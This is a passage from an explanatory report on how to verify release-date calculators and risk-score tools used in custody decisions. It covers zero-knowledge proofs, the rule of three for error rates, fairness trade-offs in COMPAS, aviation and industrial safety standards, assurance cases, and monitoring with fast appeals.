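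The county now announces that her total is 2 points and that her random numbers add up to 5. An outsider checks this by multiplying the two published numbers. The product, 18 × 8 = 144, leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 23. The two announced sums give 2² × 3⁵ = 972, which also leaves 6. The remainders match because multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents. The outsider has confirmed the total but still doesn't know whether she missed two court dates, or missed one and had a charge pending.

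With a divisor as small as 23, the county could easily find a second set of facts that fits the published 18 and later claim that it had sealed those. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second set for those on today's computers. A full zero-knowledge proof also has to show that the sealed facts are possible ones, for instance that the pending charge counts as 0 or 1 and not as −3. It can also cover the comparison with the 2-point limit without revealing the total, so that the public sees only "release" or "detain" and a proof that the rule requires that decision.

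### A perfect proof of a bad rule

Such proofs establish procedural regularity, but not whether the rule is just. ICE could have committed to version 6.4 of its tool on the day it removed the release option, then produced valid proofs that it applied that version correctly in all of the roughly 6,900 New York cases that followed. Louisiana could prove that it calculated Alexander's score by the same formula as everyone else's.

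A proof also cannot correct a wrong record, so each defendant needs to see her own entry in the log. The agency might leave cases out, which auditors can catch by checking that everyone on the list of people in custody has an entry. Where an official makes the final decision, as at ICE, the proof covers only the recommendation, but the log should still record what the official did. The plaintiffs' lawyers went back to court in 2025 because of ICE's own data on final decisions.

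Zero-knowledge proofs can hide the rule as well as the records, but hiding the rule would usually be a mistake in custody decisions. If ICE had kept its table secret and published only proofs, the public would have had strong evidence that the agency was following its rule consistently, but could not have known that the rule no longer allowed the tool to recommend release. The agency should publish the full rule and use the cryptography to protect detainees' records.

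## How much evidence would be enough

Before reviewers approve a release program, somebody has to decide how often it may be wrong. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a public authority set the acceptable failure rate, since no major AI law or framework does, and that testers then check whether the system meets it. They compare the acceptable rate to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will accept for the sake of mobility.

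Setting the error limits before testing matters because an agency that tests first can choose limits its program already meets. For custody decisions it would need at least two, one for people held too long and one for people released too early, since these mistakes harm different people. If a prison service releases 50,000 people a year, a limit of 1 in 1,000 allows 50 wrong dates and a limit of 1 in 10,000 allows five, but no test can show which number is tolerable.

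### The rule of three

Suppose testers compare a calculator's dates with the correct ones in *n* cases and find no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and 3,000 cases, that chance is just under 5%. So either the error rate is below 1 in 1,000, or the testers got a result that had less than a 5% chance of happening. Statisticians call this 95% confidence.

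As a rule, *n* error-free cases support, at 95% confidence, an error rate below about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise take a short run of operations without complications as proof of safety. Supporting an error rate below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 error-free cases, and supporting one below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000. For 99% confidence, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give 4,600 and 46,000.

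The rule requires large samples. Even if the UK Ministry of Justice had found no mistakes in the 386 releases it checked for Owens, the sample would have supported only the claim that the error rate was below about 1 in 130. The simple formula works only if testers find no errors. If they find one, they need about 4,750 cases to support a rate below 1 in 1,000. If they fix the error, they cannot keep the original 3,000 results, because those came from a different version of the program.

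The rule also applies separately to each kind of case. If only 90 of the 3,000 prisoners had overlapping sentences, the test supports an error rate below 1 in 30 for people like them. Drug researchers use the rule this way for age groups and for men and women, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

### When a clean record misleads

The calculation assumes that future cases will come from the same mix as the tested ones. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the mix must be identical, not just similar. In Washington State, testers could have tried the faulty formula on 3,000 sentences without enhancements and found nothing wrong. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) makes the general point that a program may have passed because all the inputs were easy, and that assessors need other evidence to rule this out.

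Test results go out of date when the law changes, however well the sample was chosen. If a legislature changes the credit that prisoners can earn, earlier results don't show whether the system calculates the new credit correctly, so the count of checked cases has to start again for everyone the change affects.

Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, lists further conditions. The program must begin each case in the same state, because a calculator that kept a number from the previous prisoner's file might fail only when two files came in a particular order. Testers must notice every failure, which is difficult for late releases because they attract little attention. Testers must also know about anything outside the program that affected the results. In one assessment Ladkin describes, the developer was sure the software did not depend on GPS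 signals, but it soon stopped working properly after the assessors switched on a GPS jammer. A release-date calculator might similarly depend on another agency's database that happened to be working throughout the test.

A record of correct decisions can't rule out sabotage. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software that stops doing its job when a particular combination of inputs switches on a maintenance mode. The customer may not know the combination, and records of past use usually don't include it. A saboteur's hidden trigger works in much the same way, except that the saboteur chooses the victim. If the trigger affects one prisoner in 50,000, the error rate can still be below 1 in 10,000 even though the sabotage succeeded. Levy and Perl exclude malicious attacks from what their test certifies. An agency therefore needs to analyse the code as well as count clean cases.

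### Fairness is several requirements, and they conflict

The rule of three is of little use for risk scores because testers have no correct scores to compare them with. They can check only how well the scores match what groups of people later did, and there are several ways to do that. A dispute over COMPAS in Broward County, Florida, showed how much the choice of method matters.

ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, found that about the same share of black and white defendants with a high rating went on to reoffend. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) proved that the two findings are connected. If a high rating carries the same chance of reoffending in two groups that reoffend at different rates, the score must have different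 error rates for the two groups.

In each of two example groups of 1,000 people, 60% of those with a high rating reoffend (the score's precision), and the score misses 40% of the reoffenders.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders with a high rating | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone with a high rating | 500 | 300 |
| People with a high rating who do not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
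| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Share of those people with a high rating | 40% | 17% |

The last row is the false-positive rate. Chouldechova gives a formula for it, in which *p* is the base rate, meaning the share of the whole group that reoffends:

false-positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − share of reoffenders missed)

For group A this is 1 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 0.40, and for group B it is 0.429 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 0.17. The second and third factors are the same in both groups, so the whole difference comes from the base rates. In the Broward data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. A score with the same precision and the same miss rate for both groups would have a false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

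If a high rating leads to 30 days in custody, this difference means that people who would not have reoffended spend an average of 12 days there in group A and about five in group B. A designer could try to bring group A's false-positive rate down to 17% while still missing 40% of its reoffenders. But precision in group A would then have to be 78%, so a high rating would indicate a different likelihood of reoffending in each group.

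The same conflict affects human decisions, because the formula applies to any method of sorting people into two categories. A judge whose detention decisions were equally precise for both groups, and who missed the same share of reoffenders in each, would also detain a larger share of harmless people in group A. Selective labels would make this harder to notice. The conflict is therefore no reason to prefer judges to software, but it does mean that "verified as fair" is meaningless until somebody has chosen a measure of fairness. Chouldechova says that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

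The base rates are also disputable because they depend on arrests, and part of the gap between 51% and 39% may reflect policing rather than behaviour. The Partnership on AI accepts that no tool can satisfy every measure, and suggests avoiding tools with an extreme gap in either precision or false positives. This rule would be workable if a legislature set a numerical threshold for "extreme".

### What aircraft, factories and security products must show

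Engineers in other fields have had to decide how much evidence is enough for software that can kill people. Aviation authorities use a standard called DO-178C. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains that the standard sorts software into five levels by the worst effect a fault could have on the aircraft. Level A is the most critical, and Level E has no requirements.

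For a critical function such as flight control, Levy and Perl give a limit of one failure in a billion hours of use. By the rule of three, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years, to show that software meets this limit. This helps explain why DO-178C relies heavily on evidence about how engineers wrote and checked the software, including records that link requirements, code and tests.

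The required tests depend on the software's level, according to *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025). Level C tests must run every statement in the code. Level B tests must make every decision come out both true and false, and Level A tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

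Suppose a program releases a prisoner if he has served a third of his sentence and his offence is not on an excluded list. One test that ends in release and one that ends in refusal are enough for Level B. But if the prisoner in the refusal test hadn't served long enough, a program that ignored the list would pass both tests. Level A requires a third test, with a prisoner who has served a third of his sentence but whose offence is on the list.

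Somebody other than the author must review the evidence, and *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) notes that higher levels require more independence. The FAA then approves the software only as part of a specific product. However, Holloway and Graydon stress that DO-178C depends on the system's requirements being right. Washington's wrong formula could have passed at Level A if officials had supplied it as a requirement. Levy and Perl repeat a claim that no commercial airliner has crashed because of a failure in software certified under the standard, but the claim presumably excludes accidents in which the software correctly followed a bad requirement.

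IEC 61508 covers industrial safety systems, such as one that opens a relief valve when a chemical reactor overheats. It has four levels for such safety functions. The highest requires that the valve fail to open less than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. By the rule of three, supporting that figure would take 30,000 successful openings. Ladkin and Littlewood point out that, oddly, the standard does not require anyone to demonstrate this reliability for the software. It recommends development methods instead, and they know of very few cases where anyone has adequately demonstrated the figure. The standard also requires assessors to be independent of the developers, and at the highest level they should come from a separate organisation.

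The Common Criteria, an international standard for security products, is the most relevant to sabotage. The supplier states which threats the product should resist, a licensed laboratory examines the product and tries to break it, and a national body certifies the result. The highest of the seven standard assurance levels requires formal methods in the design. The certificate covers a particular version of the product and the threats the supplier stated, so a supplier that leaves out a threat can get a certificate that is accurate but not very useful.

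A custody agency could copy several of these practices. It could base the required level of evidence on the worst harm the program could cause, and do so before anyone designs it. It could also have outsiders review the evidence, approve one version for one use, and pay a laboratory to attack it. Other parts of the approach do not transfer well. A factory can often make a faulty system safe by shutting it down, but if an agency shuts down a release program, the prisoners stay in their cells. The agency also gets no sign that a detention was needless, while engineers can tell when a valve has failed to open.

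### Putting the argument in writing

An assurance case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system has some property in the place where people will use it. Holloway and Graydon divide it into claims, evidence, the reasoning that connects them, the context, and the assumptions. For a release-date calculator, the main claim might be that it keeps nobody in prison past the lawful date. That claim needs at least four others:

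- The specification matches the law. Two lawyers, working separately, wrote the same requirements from the statute and the court rulings.
- The program meets the specification. There is a formal proof, which a second tool has checked.
- The records are correct. Staff compared a random sample with the original court orders.
- Prisons run the approved version. The published commitments and logs match.

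This format makes the weakest part easier to find. Under it, Washington's prison department would have had to write down its evidence that the new formula followed the *King* ruling, and someone comparing the formula with the ruling might have noticed the missing subtraction.

If separate tests support an error rate below 1 in 1,000 for each of the four claims, the whole process could fail in as many as 4 cases in 1,000. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that adding limits like this is too pessimistic. The four true rates are unlikely to all be at their limits. Testing the whole process, from the court's order to the prison gate, gives a more useful figure.

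An assurance case can also be well organized and still be wrong. Holloway and Graydon leave words like "compelling" and "valid" out of their definition because a case may be neither. They also found it hard to reconstruct the reasons behind DO-178C. The committee that wrote it broadly agreed on what to require, but much less on why. Developers should therefore write the case while they build the program, and someone who represents prisoners should have enough time and access to look for gaps in it.

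### Trying the program before it counts

An agency can run a new program on live cases while staff keep making the decisions without seeing its results. Suppose the program and the staff disagree about 40 of 3,000 release dates, and investigators find that the staff were wrong in 37 cases and the program in three. The program is clearly better than the staff. But three errors in 3,000 cases are compatible with a true error rate as high as about 1 in 390, so the test does not show that the program meets a limit of 1 in 1,000. The agency would have to decide whether to adopt it as an improvement or wait for a better version.

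Investigators should also check some of the cases where the program and the staff agree, since both may be using the same wrong formula. If the trial reveals that a prison is holding someone unlawfully, the agency has to release him, even though the program was not supposed to affect anyone yet.

Running a risk score in parallel is less informative. It shows how often the score would have changed the decision, but it can't show which decision was better because of selective labels. A randomised trial like those in Wisconsin and Utah is the natural next step.

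After the parallel run, the agency can introduce the program in stages. At first, the program's date might take effect only if a staff member has independently calculated the same date. The program could then handle the simplest sentences alone, and the complicated ones later. Before the first stage begins, the agency should set the conditions for moving to the next stage and for stopping. Otherwise managers who have promised a launch date will be tempted to explain away the errors.

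### Monitoring and a fast appeal

Suppose the program handles 1,000 releases a month, and staff check 100 of them at random by hand. A change in the law then raises the error rate to 1 in 100. Staff have a 63% chance of finding at least one error in the first month and a 95% chance within three months, by which time about 30 people have been given the wrong release date. If staff instead check 300 cases in the first month after the change, they reach the same 95% chance after only about 10 people have been affected. An agency should therefore do most of its checking just after something changes.

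Risk scores need monitoring too, because the behaviour they predict can change. If a court starts sending text reminders and fewer defendants miss hearings, the old risk scores will be too high. Levy and Perl suggest a monitor that detects conditions outside the tested range and switches to a safe fallback. In a custody system, the fallback could be a judge who must decide by a deadline.

Some errors will get through anyway, so people need a fast way to challenge them. Suppose the program wrongly adds 90 days to each of ten sentences a year, or 900 days in total. If all ten prisoners appeal and a reviewer frees each of them two days after the lawful date, the total falls to 20 days. If only five appeal, the total is 460 days. The agency should therefore give every prisoner the calculation automatically, well before the release date, in a form that a lawyer or relative can check. The reviewer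 must have the power to order release, not just to ask the agency to look again.

Appeals are also evidence about the program, but a small number proves little because people may not know that their dates are wrong. After each successful appeal, officials should search for everyone else with the same problem and correct it promptly, which did not happen in Washington.

### Matching the evidence to the decision

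Every program that affects custody needs an approved version, a list of inputs limited to those it needs, and an analysis of its code for malicious behaviour. Any further evidence required should depend on what the program decides. The table is this report's synthesis, not a published standard, and its numbers are examples that a legislature or regulator would have to confirm or replace.

| What the program does | Evidence before use | Evidence during use |
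|---|---|---|
| Calculates release dates | Requirements that lawyers wrote from the statute; a formal proof or a check of every input; no errors in 3,000 independent live cases, or 30,000 if the limit is 1 in 10,000; separate counts for complicated sentences | Random checks by hand, with more after each change in the law; a review of disputed dates within two days by someone who can order release |
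| Recommends an outcome from a risk score | Proof or exhaustive testing that the score follows its published rule; local validation for each group; a public choice of cut-off and fairness measure; a randomised trial of decisions with and without the score | Records of overrides and outcomes; new validation when the law, policing or population changes; a hearing before a judge who can reject the recommendation |
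| Releases people automatically | Proof that the program can only release someone or refer the case to a judge; the evidence above for any date or score it uses; a trial on randomly chosen eligible people, with a publicly chosen limit on new offences | Outcomes after release; waiting times and outcomes for people it refers; a strict deadline for their hearings |
| Detains people automatically | If the law fixes the length of a sentence, the evidence for date calculation. If detention depends on a prediction, all the evidence above for scores, and a trial showing fewer needless detentions than judges order, with no more offending | For sentences, the same checks and review as for dates. For predictions, some random releases just above the cut-off, and a prompt individual hearing that can free the person, so that the program's decision is only provisional |
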